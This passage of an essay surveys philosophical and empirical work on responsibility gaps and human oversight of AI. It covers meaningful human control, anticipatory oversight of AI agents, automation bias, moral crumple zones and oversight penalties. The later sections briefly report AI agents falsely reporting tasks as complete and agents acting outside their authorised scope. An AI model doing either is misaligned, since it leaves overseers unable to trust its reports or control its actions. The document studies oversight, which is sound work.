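Matthias called the result a *responsibility gap*. He thought society had to give up either learning machines or holding anyone responsible for their behaviour.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci read Matthias's argument as one about blame. It is much weaker as an argument about forward-looking responsibility, because van de Poel and Sand require only that a person control supervisory actions that would normally secure the outcome. A dog owner cannot predict everything his dog will do, but he can be responsible for making sure it doesn't bite anyone, because he can keep it on a lead. A company may be unable to predict how its delivery robot will behave at each crossing, but it can limit the robot's speed, keep it off busy streets and recall it. If no such measure would make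 the robot safe enough, the company can still decide not to run it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue that a military commander may be culpable for deploying a weapon he knows to be unpredictable if it kills civilians, even though he could not have foreseen what the weapon would do.

Other philosophers accept some gaps in blame. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that buildings and bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society can accept this if engineers have kept the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that it is much harder to say what reasonable care involves for AI than for bridges. They also worry that "technically feasible" would let engineers decide how much risk the public must accept.

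They also describe a forward-looking gap, the *active responsibility gap*, which arises when people who design, control or use AI are unaware of their obligations, or lack the ability or motivation to meet them. In one of their examples, the manager of an IT company sincerely believes that her products benefit the public, and that limiting their harm to people's privacy or political freedom is not her job. In another, soldiers know that they must use an AI-based weapon lawfully, but they lack the training to do so, or the capacity to resist pressure from their superiors.

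These examples need different remedies. The manager has the responsibility whether or not she believes it, provided she could influence her products. She only needs to recognize it, so her company or the law should make it clear to her. If the untrained soldiers cannot ensure that the weapon is used lawfully, the responsibility belongs to whoever can train them or withhold the weapon. If no one could do either, there would be a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because someone ought to be responsible but nobody would meet the conditions.

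Philosophers still disagree about whether the responsibility gap is one problem and whether AI created it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces it to the problem of many hands and the question of whether groups can be responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

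Software engineers have a more practical interest in the mismatch between the responsibility people have on paper and the control they actually have. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for finding this mismatch while a system is still being designed. Like Sommerville's responsibility models, the method uses a table, which links what the system does and the part people play to the gaps that could result, and then to the oversight that would close them. Experts rated the documents produced with this method higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven measures of quality. But most of the participants were students, and Mao and colleagues have not yet tested the method in an industrial project.

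### Meaningful human control

If such gaps come from a lack of control, the remedy is to design systems that people can control in the right way. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for this in their theory of *meaningful human control*. The conditions apply to the whole sociotechnical system, including the people and rules around the machine.

The first condition is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if a different reason would lead it to behave differently. Suppose a passenger tells her self-driving car that she would rather arrive safely than quickly. If the car would drive the same way had she said the opposite, it is not tracking that reason.

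Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished *proximal* reasons for a single action, such as a reason to brake now, from *distal* reasons, such as a plan to get home safely. An automated car may brake correctly for every pedestrian and still take a route that its passenger would think reckless.

The second condition is *tracing*. For each of the system's relevant actions, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what the system can and cannot do. That person must also know that she may have to answer for the system's behaviour, and be able to do so.

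Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine constantly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think an unsupervised car could be under meaningful human control in a dedicated lane with readable signs and predictable traffic. An unsupervised weapon on a present-day battlefield probably could not, because it would miss too many morally relevant facts.

Tracking reasons does not by itself determine who is responsible. Everyone has reason not to injure people, so a system's responding to that reason does not connect it with any particular person. Baum and colleagues take this worry from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp and answer it by appealing to roles. A doctor and a journalist may both have reason to keep secrets, but what each must keep secret, and for whom, depends on her role. If a system tracks the reasons a doctor has because of her role, its conduct is connected with her in particular.

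### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents. Their main example is an agent that works as secretary to the leader of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and refers some matters to her. It handles dozens of items an hour, some of them confidential.

Suppose Helen oversees an agent that handles 40 items an hour for eight hours a day. Checking each of the 320 items for half a minute would take her two hours and forty minutes and remove most of the benefit of having the agent. She could read summaries instead, but these might reveal a problem only after the harm was done.

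Checking actions one at a time could also miss what matters most, which is their combined effect. Suppose 100 people ask for meetings in one week, 20 of them students. The agent declines 15 of the students and 16 of the other 80. Each refusal has a good reason, since students often ask at short notice and the time has already gone to someone else. But the agent has turned away 75 per cent of the students and 20 per cent of everyone else, which Helen would never have approved. Similarly, she might not mind the agent sending an unpublished manuscript to one colleague who asks for it, but object strongly if it sent the manuscript to six.

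The proposed solution is *anticipatory oversight*. Before the agent starts work, Helen writes a *normative agenda* with four kinds of content:

- **Purposes**: what the agent should achieve, and which aims come first if they conflict.
- **Limits**: what it may and may not do, and which information it may use.
- **Considerations**: the values and commitments that should guide it where the rules give no answer, such as her commitment to her students.
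- **Escalation conditions**: when it must stop and refer a matter to her, for example when it is uncertain or the stakes are high.

Helen starts with what her roles already require, such as the university's rules on confidentiality. She does not have to think of everything, and Baum and colleagues doubt that she could. After a week she inspects the record, finds the pattern of refusals and changes the agenda. The agent may now move a student's meeting but not decline it, and must alert her if any student has waited more than ten days. She repeats the inspection each week. Anticipatory oversight does not replace intervention, because the escalation conditions determine when the agent must involve her.

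An agenda has no effect unless the agent responds to it, and Baum and colleagues describe three ways to ensure that it does. Developers can train the agent to respond to the reasons in the agenda, build restrictions into its software, or impose limits from outside, such as blocking its access to certain files. The technology must also meet three conditions. The agenda has to express reasons and their exceptions, not only a list of rules (*articulability*). Helen must be able to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda over many actions (*inspectability*). Her revisions must also take effect reliably and soon enough (*modifiability*).

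In effect, Helen gives the agent discretion in the sense of judgment, because it chooses the process within limits and for reasons she has set. She can discuss an instruction with a human secretary, who also learns the customs of the office. Baum and colleagues think she cannot rely on this with an AI agent, so she has to spell out what a human secretary would pick up.

### Does good oversight discharge the responsibility?

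Baum and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that overseeing an agent in this way does not merely help Helen to fulfil a forward-looking responsibility but *is* the fulfilling of it. They have three premises:

1. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation, grounded in a person's role, to guard against the harms that her activities may impose on others.
2. Anticipatory oversight is grounded in roles too, because the agenda expresses what her roles require of her.
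3. When the activity is deploying an AI agent, guarding against those harms consists in setting and maintaining the agenda. There is nothing further she must do.

They add that the oversight must be genuine, so writing an agenda and never reading the logs does not count. If nobody can oversee a system, the obligation is to wait before deploying it. They also limit "nothing further" to her role as the agent's overseer. The provider still has to supply an agent she can oversee, and her employer may have obligations too.

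The first premise is narrower than van de Poel's idea of forward-looking responsibility, which also covers good outcomes and can be based on a promise rather than a role. But the argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is the most doubtful.

Suppose Helen has a good agenda and inspects the record every Friday. On Tuesday, she happens to notice that the agent is about to send a student's unpublished paper to a journalist. No escalation condition applies, but she clearly has to stop it. Baum and colleagues could reply that monitoring the agent and stepping in are part of maintaining her oversight, just as they count the decision whether to deploy it as part of the practice. But the more they count as oversight, the less informative the premise becomes. It is trivially true that nothing beyond oversight is required if oversight includes everything that guarding against harm requires.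 If oversight includes only setting the agenda, inspecting the record and revising the agenda, more is sometimes required.

As a supervisor, Helen also has to see to it that her students are supervised, a result that no agenda can deliver. After she corrects the agenda, the 15 students the agent turned away still need to see her. She might keep an afternoon free for them or tell them to bypass the agent and ring her. On Goodin's account, a person responsible for an outcome must be ready to change or replace a failing process, and the agent is only one process Helen could use.

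The claim is more plausible if it is limited to the agent's own conduct. On that reading, Helen normally fulfils her responsibility for what the agent does by overseeing it well, but she owes the people it deals with more than good oversight.

### Answering without being at fault

When an agent causes harm, Baum and colleagues ask whether Helen's agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected and revised it as carefully as the risks required. They do not ask whether she foresaw or controlled the particular message that caused the harm. She gave up that control when she delegated the work.

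They call her backward-looking responsibility *strict moral answerability*, an idea from their co-author Maximilian Kiener. This form of accountability has three features. First, Helen owes an explanation, and deserves blame only if she can give neither a justification nor an excuse. Second, she owes it to particular people, such as the students who lost their supervision, and they may demand it even if she cannot reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. Third, she owes it whether or not she was at fault.

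The third feature is controversial. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to avoid by responding to the reasons against it. If nobody could have foreseen a leak, Helen had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. Helen had no chance to respond at the moment of the leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions, which is also a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

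Kiener's reply depends on how broadly we describe the harm. Helen could take precautions against "leaks of confidential papers", but perhaps not against "a leak through a fault that nobody knew existed". If the description is broad enough, she had an earlier opportunity to guard against almost anything. Her role can set some limit, since a research supervisor has to protect confidential papers but does not have to prevent every harm that follows from an email.

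Strict answerability is consistent with Adams's view that Ed owes the college an explanation simply because the dormitory is late. It does not require wrongdoing, as van de Poel's account of accountability does. But Baum and colleagues hold that Helen has met her forward-looking obligation if her oversight was good, even when a paper leaks. In this they are closer to van de Poel and Sand, who think a transport director can fully meet her responsibility even if passengers are hurt.

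Who has to answer depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agenda was inadequate | Helen did not mention that students have priority | Helen |
| The inspection was careless | The record showed the refusals, but she did not read it | Helen |
| The system could not take up the agenda | The software kept her rules but lost their exceptions | The provider |
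| The agent did not comply | It sent out a paper despite a clear prohibition | The provider |
| None of these | A paper leaked in a way that nobody could have foreseen | Helen, without blame |

More than one party may have to answer for the same harm. If the agent ignores a clear prohibition, the collaborator whose paper it sent out may ask Helen why she used such an agent and ask the provider why the agent disobeyed. Baum and colleagues hold that Helen and the provider are both fully answerable, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. On their view, the usual problem is too much responsibility rather than a gap, and institutions have to decide who should answer first. They treat who must pay compensation as a separate question.

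### Luck and the appearance of control

Suppose two group leaders write the same agenda with the same care, but only one has a paper leak. Baum and colleagues accept that luck still plays a part. Once Helen has delegated her correspondence, luck lies more in whether her agenda happened to anticipate the cases that arose than in whether the agent gets a particular message right. They deny that this makes bad luck her fault. She is answerable either way, but she has an excuse if she could not reasonably have anticipated the case.

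This protects her from unfair blame, but luck still determines who has to explain herself, since nobody will ask the leader whose papers stayed safe. Baum and colleagues say that accepting some luck is part of having a role. That seems fair to Helen, who chose to use the agent and gains from it, but it is less fair to an employee whose manager tells her to oversee an agent she did not choose.

Another objection is that agendas, logs and inspection records could create an illusion of control. A company might keep perfect files while no one controlled its agents. Baum and colleagues reply that their conditions make this easier to detect. An agenda that gives reasons looks different from a compliance checklist, and an inspector who compares many actions with the agenda does more than file a report. The overseer also remains answerable however good her paperwork is. They concede that none of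 this prevents the illusion, because it only helps someone who looks closely, and the overseer may prefer not to look.

Baum and colleagues also doubt that current technology meets their three conditions. They cite a 2026 study in which Shapira and colleagues tried to make working AI agents fail and found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. Baum and colleagues conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on conditions that nobody can yet meet, people should postpone using the agent.

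Their account is harder to apply to the AI Act. They suggest that writing the agenda could be part of a deployer's obligations under Article 26, though providers might supply a default version. They leave open whether writing the agenda could change a system so much that the law would treat the deployer as a provider, with a provider's obligations.

But their account covers only a single person who oversees one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it can apply to institutions. Many deployers are companies or public bodies. A bank may write the agenda in one department, buy the agent through another and appoint a loan officer in a third to oversee the agent. Article 26 requires the bank to ensure that she has the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not expressly require the bank to let her change the agenda, and without that power she cannot do much of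 what anticipatory oversight involves.

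## When can a human overseer actually meet the responsibility?

Suppose a bank appoints a loan officer, Grace, to oversee the system that decides on loan applications, and makes her responsible for preventing unfair refusals. On van de Poel and Sand's account, she can have this responsibility only if she controls supervisory actions that would normally prevent such refusals. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out in more detail what an overseer needs.

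They think the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk, and propose four conditions for doing so effectively. Grace has *causal power* if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, for example by overruling a refusal. She has *epistemic access* if she knows enough to recognise an unfair refusal and correct it. She has *self-control* if she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it through. She has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

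On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make Grace morally responsible for reducing the risk. She is an effective overseer if she also has fitting intentions. How much of each she needs depends on the work. Someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need the power to disregard a ranking and report problems to the provider.

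### What an overseer owes when a condition is missing

Suppose the bank's software lets Grace enter corrections but sends out the original decisions anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a *pseudo-option*, like a stop button that does not work. Grace's task is to prevent unfair refusals, but she cannot be morally obligated to prevent them because she has no means of doing so. The bank kept that obligation when it gave Grace the job, and it could meet it by repairing the software or no longer using the system.

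Grace has a duty to report the fault once she discovers it. If the bank does nothing, she should refuse to sign off the decisions, because applicants and inspectors will take her signature as evidence that someone could have changed them. If instead she can overrule a rejection, but only by doing an hour of paperwork, she keeps her responsibility because she can still change the decision. The bank is then at fault for making that responsibility so hard to meet.

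An overseer who lacks knowledge often still has the obligation, because finding out is part of meeting it. If Grace does not understand the scores but could take a course on them, she should take it. If nobody can explain the scores and she has no other evidence about the applicants, she should say that she cannot judge the decisions, and the bank must restrict or withdraw the system.

The responsibility is harder to meet when an overseer does not know what she is missing, since she cannot report a gap she is unaware of. In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one such case in a report that August. An overseer who assumes that her agent stays within its limits may see no reason to check. Her employer can test for what she misses by adding known errors to the work she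 reviews and counting how many she finds.

Self-control can fail because of the job or because of the person. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job in which so little happens that a normal person's mind will wander. She cannot be obliged to stay alert for longer than people are able to, so her employer has to shorten the shifts or vary the work. After a sleepless night she may be just as inattentive, but she could have told her manager before she started. She has a duty to do so while she can still recognise the problem, and if she doesn't, her later inattention is a poor excuse.

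Bad intentions do not remove the obligation. In another of their examples, a racist who oversees a university's admissions software overrules it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He could do the job properly, so he is fully responsible for not doing it.

Some conflicts of intention come from the role itself. A manager may have to check hiring software for unfairness while also inviting only the best candidates to interview. If she can correct an unfairness only by inviting people whose applications look weaker, her two duties conflict. She should tell her employer, who should give one of them to someone else.

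In several of these cases, only the people who designed the job can fix it. Ben Green, a policy researcher who analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight, argues that institutions should produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. That would put the burden of proof on the bank, which can change the job, and Grace would not have to prove afterwards that the job was impossible.

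### Measuring what the human adds

Even if Grace can overrule every refusal, she may rarely change what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much a person contributes beyond the machine. They use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. Their formula is

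*Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)*

Here *Z* is the action finally taken, and the *Y*s are the machine's measurements, its analysis of them and the action it selects. *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about the final action before one knows any of the *Y*s. The slash inside the brackets means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty that remains when one knows all the *Y*s. Douer and Meyer attribute that remaining uncertainty to the human.

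If the machine makes one of two recommendations, *Y*, and the human then chooses one of two actions, *X*, the formula becomes

*Resp(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)*

Suppose the system recommends approving 50 of 100 applications and refusing 50, and Grace follows 45 recommendations of each kind. She also approves 50 and refuses 50, so *H(X)* and *H(Y)* are both 1 bit. The four combinations of recommendation and decision have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives a joint entropy, *H(X,Y)*, of 1.469 bits. Her share is therefore 0.469, or about 47 per cent. If she went against only 1 per cent of each kind of recommendation, her share would be 8 per cent, and if she always followed the system, it would be zero.

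Douer and Meyer applied the measure to the operator of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator makes the final decision on every attack, and Douer and Meyer assume she combines the machine's advice with her own observations as well as anyone could. Her share of the responsibility depends mainly on her sensitivity and the machine's, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. Her share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as sensitive.

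The operator's assigned role is the same in every case. Using terms that go back to Hart, they conclude that her *role responsibility* can far exceed her *causal responsibility*, and that simply requiring a human "in the loop" can be misleading. In their model, her causal share is the same whether she must approve each attack or may only veto it. She contributes more if she has information the machine lacks, or if she and its designers disagree about which errors are worse.

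But a small share does not prove that an overseer cannot meet her responsibility. If the bank's system made no mistakes in 100 applications, Grace would score zero even if she had checked every one and would have stopped a bad decision. If she ignored the system and tossed a coin, she would score 100 per cent. The share measures how far her choices vary independently of the machine's, not how good they are. Forward-looking responsibility depends on what she could do in the rare case that goes wrong. A share near zero is a bad sign mainly when the system is known to have made many errors over the same period.

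### Testing the measure

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students who acted as quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, while a system showed a red or green signal. Half had an easy version of the task and half a hard one. Each student made 100 decisions with an accurate system and 100 with a less accurate one, but only the last 50 with each system counted.

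The table converts the reported sensitivities into the percentage of correct decisions, assuming that missed defects and false alarms are equally likely.

| Student alone | System alone | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Student and system together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 71% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 84% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 90% |

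The predictions were fairly close except when students who were weak inspectors used an accurate system. These students contributed almost four times as much as they should have, because they overestimated their own ability, and together with the system they did worse than the system would have done alone. Their larger share in the outcome was therefore a reason to give them less influence or better training. When the student and the system were equally good, they did better together than either did alone.

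The students also rated how much they had contributed. Their ratings followed the same pattern as the measured shares and were lower when an accurate system left them less to add.

We cannot use the average share to decide who should answer for a particular accident. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals after staff failed to act on a warning from the bank's risk systems. Its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning that turns out to be right. They add measures for single events, including one of how reasonable a person's action was given what she knew.

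Their worked example can be put in terms of fraud. One payment in five is fraudulent, and the system flags 69 per cent of fraudulent payments and 7 per cent of honest ones. On that evidence alone, a flagged payment has a 72 per cent chance of being fraudulent. For one flagged payment, the clerk's own checks alone would put the chance at 1 per cent. Taking both together, the chance is 8 per cent.

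A correct decision earns 10 points, wrongly blocking a payment loses 10, and letting a fraud through loses 20. With an 8% chance of fraud, the expected value of blocking the payment is 0.08 × 10 − 0.92 × 10 = −8.4, and the expected value of releasing it is 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6. The clerk releases it, and it turns out to be fraudulent. Her decision was still reasonable, though decisions like it will turn out wrong about 8 times in 100. The bank may ask her to explain it, but her explanation should clear her of blame. This test needs reliable figures for the system's error rates and the strength of her own evidence, which an inquiry may not have.

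### Do overseers catch errors?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Bauer cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. When they used an AI system, automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of their errors. This is a proportion of their errors, so it does not show that they would have done better without the system.

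The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If Grace can confirm a refusal with one click but must write a page to overrule it, the bank should expect her to miss more unfair refusals, even if she has good intentions.

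People do not always follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an aircraft identification task. Participants first gave their own answer, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. The researchers defined automation bias as switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and its rate was below 10 per cent in both groups. Deciding before seeing the advice may have helped, since Sterz and colleagues suggest this as one way to keep an overseer's judgment independent. The experiment did not measure how often people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

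A real workplace provides better evidence that overseers can catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline in 2020 whose staff used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They could compare the score with what callers had told them, whereas the students in Tel Aviv had only the length of a rectangle. Whether an overseer has her own source of information may matter as much as how vigilant she is.

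Overseers can also misunderstand their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They treated a responsibility for fair marks as a duty to do the marking. Other approaches focused on the most likely or most harmful mistakes, such as those on unusual answers or on tests where a few missing points would make a student fail. Regrading every test may be safer when there are 30 of them, but no one could regrade 30,000.

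### When support removes the choice

Designers can also help an overseer by ruling out dangerous actions. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. Each time the drone got into difficulty, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI system, also simulated, left some participants all six actions and others only four, two or one. The right action was always among those left in the first nine videos, but in the last, every action led to a crash.

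Participants with only one option chose correctly more often and decided faster than those with more. They also felt less morally responsible for a crash, and felt that they had contributed less to it and known less about the situation. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly between those with two, four and six options. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not have saved the drone.

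Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in these results. Restricting the overseer made the drone safer only when it left her no meaningful choice, and then there was little reason to have an overseer. They suggest that designers may remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, and warn against keeping a few useless options just to make her feel responsible.

In the final video, participants with six options had no more power to prevent the crash than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. Their ratings may partly reflect the earlier videos, in which their choices did matter. Still, a person can feel responsible because she chose, even if every choice would have ended the same way. A manager therefore can't find out whether overseers have any control by asking whether they feel responsible. The study's participants were inexperienced and their choices had no real consequences,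 so trained drone operators might respond differently.

### Moral crumple zones

An operator with a prominent role but little control can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technological system and its reputation. Douer and Meyer use her idea to warn that designers often keep people in a system to deal with unexpected events that those people may be unable to handle.

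One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed their training, unclear procedures and the design of the control room.

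The operators had causal power under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because they could have stopped the leak by shutting a second valve. They had only partial epistemic access. Other instruments showed signs of the leak, and a supervisor who arrived later worked out what was happening and had the second valve shut, more than two hours after the accident began. It was fair to ask the operators why they had not shut it earlier, and the misleading light was a large part of a good answer. An operator can therefore be in a moral crumple zone even if she had some control, as long as people blame her for more than she controlled.

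### Is it her fault for taking the job?

An employer might reply that the operator is responsible for freely accepting the post, and this is sometimes true. If Grace knew from the start that the bank's software ignored her corrections, she did wrong by posing as a safeguard, much as an engineer does wrong by taking on work beyond her competence. She would be to blame for the pretence, but the bank would still be responsible for the refusals, because accepting the post gave her no power over them.

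Grace might reasonably accept the job before she has any control over the refusals if the bank has promised to repair the software by June. If the bank hasn't repaired it by then, she has to press the bank or resign. She might worry that the bank would replace her with someone less careful. If she has some influence over the decisions, she has a reason to stay and use it. If she has none, her care makes no difference to the applicants, and her presence only makes the system look safer than it is.

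The employer's reply is weaker if Grace could not have known about the problem when she accepted, or if the bank later doubled the number of decisions she had to check. What she could expect in return also matters. Ed, the building contractor, could set a price for the risk of delay and keep the profit if all went well. An overseer on a fixed wage usually can do neither, and may have had no other job to go to.

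In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had done too little to keep its drivers from becoming complacent. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

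Vasquez had a brake pedal and could have put her phone away. By taking the job, she accepted a responsibility to watch the road, and it was fair to blame her for not watching it. But she did not decide to remove the second person or disable the emergency braking, and taking the job did not make her responsible for those decisions.

### Penalties when oversight fails

Companies might design oversight jobs more carefully if they had to pay when oversight failed. Bauer models such a penalty in a preprint from September 2026. The penalty falls on firms that provide human backup for expert work done by AI, not on individual overseers. A client cannot see whether the people behind an AI-written report can correct it. A firm can make its claim that they can credible by pledging to pay if the report fails, because the pledge would be too expensive for a firm without real backup.

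Suppose a report is worth €100,000 and the client can prove only half of all failures. The firm must then pledge at least €200,000 to compensate the client fully on average. But it can usefully pledge no more than courts will enforce and no more than it and its insurers can pay. If courts enforce at most one and a half times the loss, the firm can usefully pledge at most €150,000, which is too little to show that the backup is real. Clients then have no reason to pay extra for the backup, and firms have less reason to maintain it.

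Firms make the problem worse if they use the same AI model to write and check reports, because many of the same errors affect both steps and failures become harder to prove. If the client could prove only a quarter of the failures, the pledge would have to be €400,000.

The ceiling also depends on what people expect of the courts. Since 2015, English courts have enforced a penalty unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that a court might count maintaining human backup as such an interest, and so allow penalties well above the loss. He also assumes that a court would do so only if pledges already distinguished real backup from pretence, which they can do only if they are large.

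Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling in either direction. With the numbers he chose for England, the tipping point is 1.77 times the loss. If firms and clients expect courts to enforce more than that, the ceiling settles at a higher level, and if they expect less, it falls to ordinary compensation. If insurers withdrew for long enough, the ceiling could fall below the tipping point and might stay there after they returned.

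Bauer has no field data. He calibrated the model from legal sources and his own earlier work, and he knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. A computer has verified part of his proof, which is good evidence that the conclusions in that part follow from his assumptions, but it doesn't show that courts behave as he assumes.

His model does not show how large a penalty an individual overseer should face, and a penalty can also make her less willing to correct the system. Sterz and colleagues think that feeling accountable can make an overseer more attentive. But they also think that an overseer who must file a report whenever she overrules the system may leave a bad decision alone for fear that she could not justify changing it. If Grace were penalized for every mistaken correction but not for the unfair refusals she let through, she would be safest if she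 never intervened.
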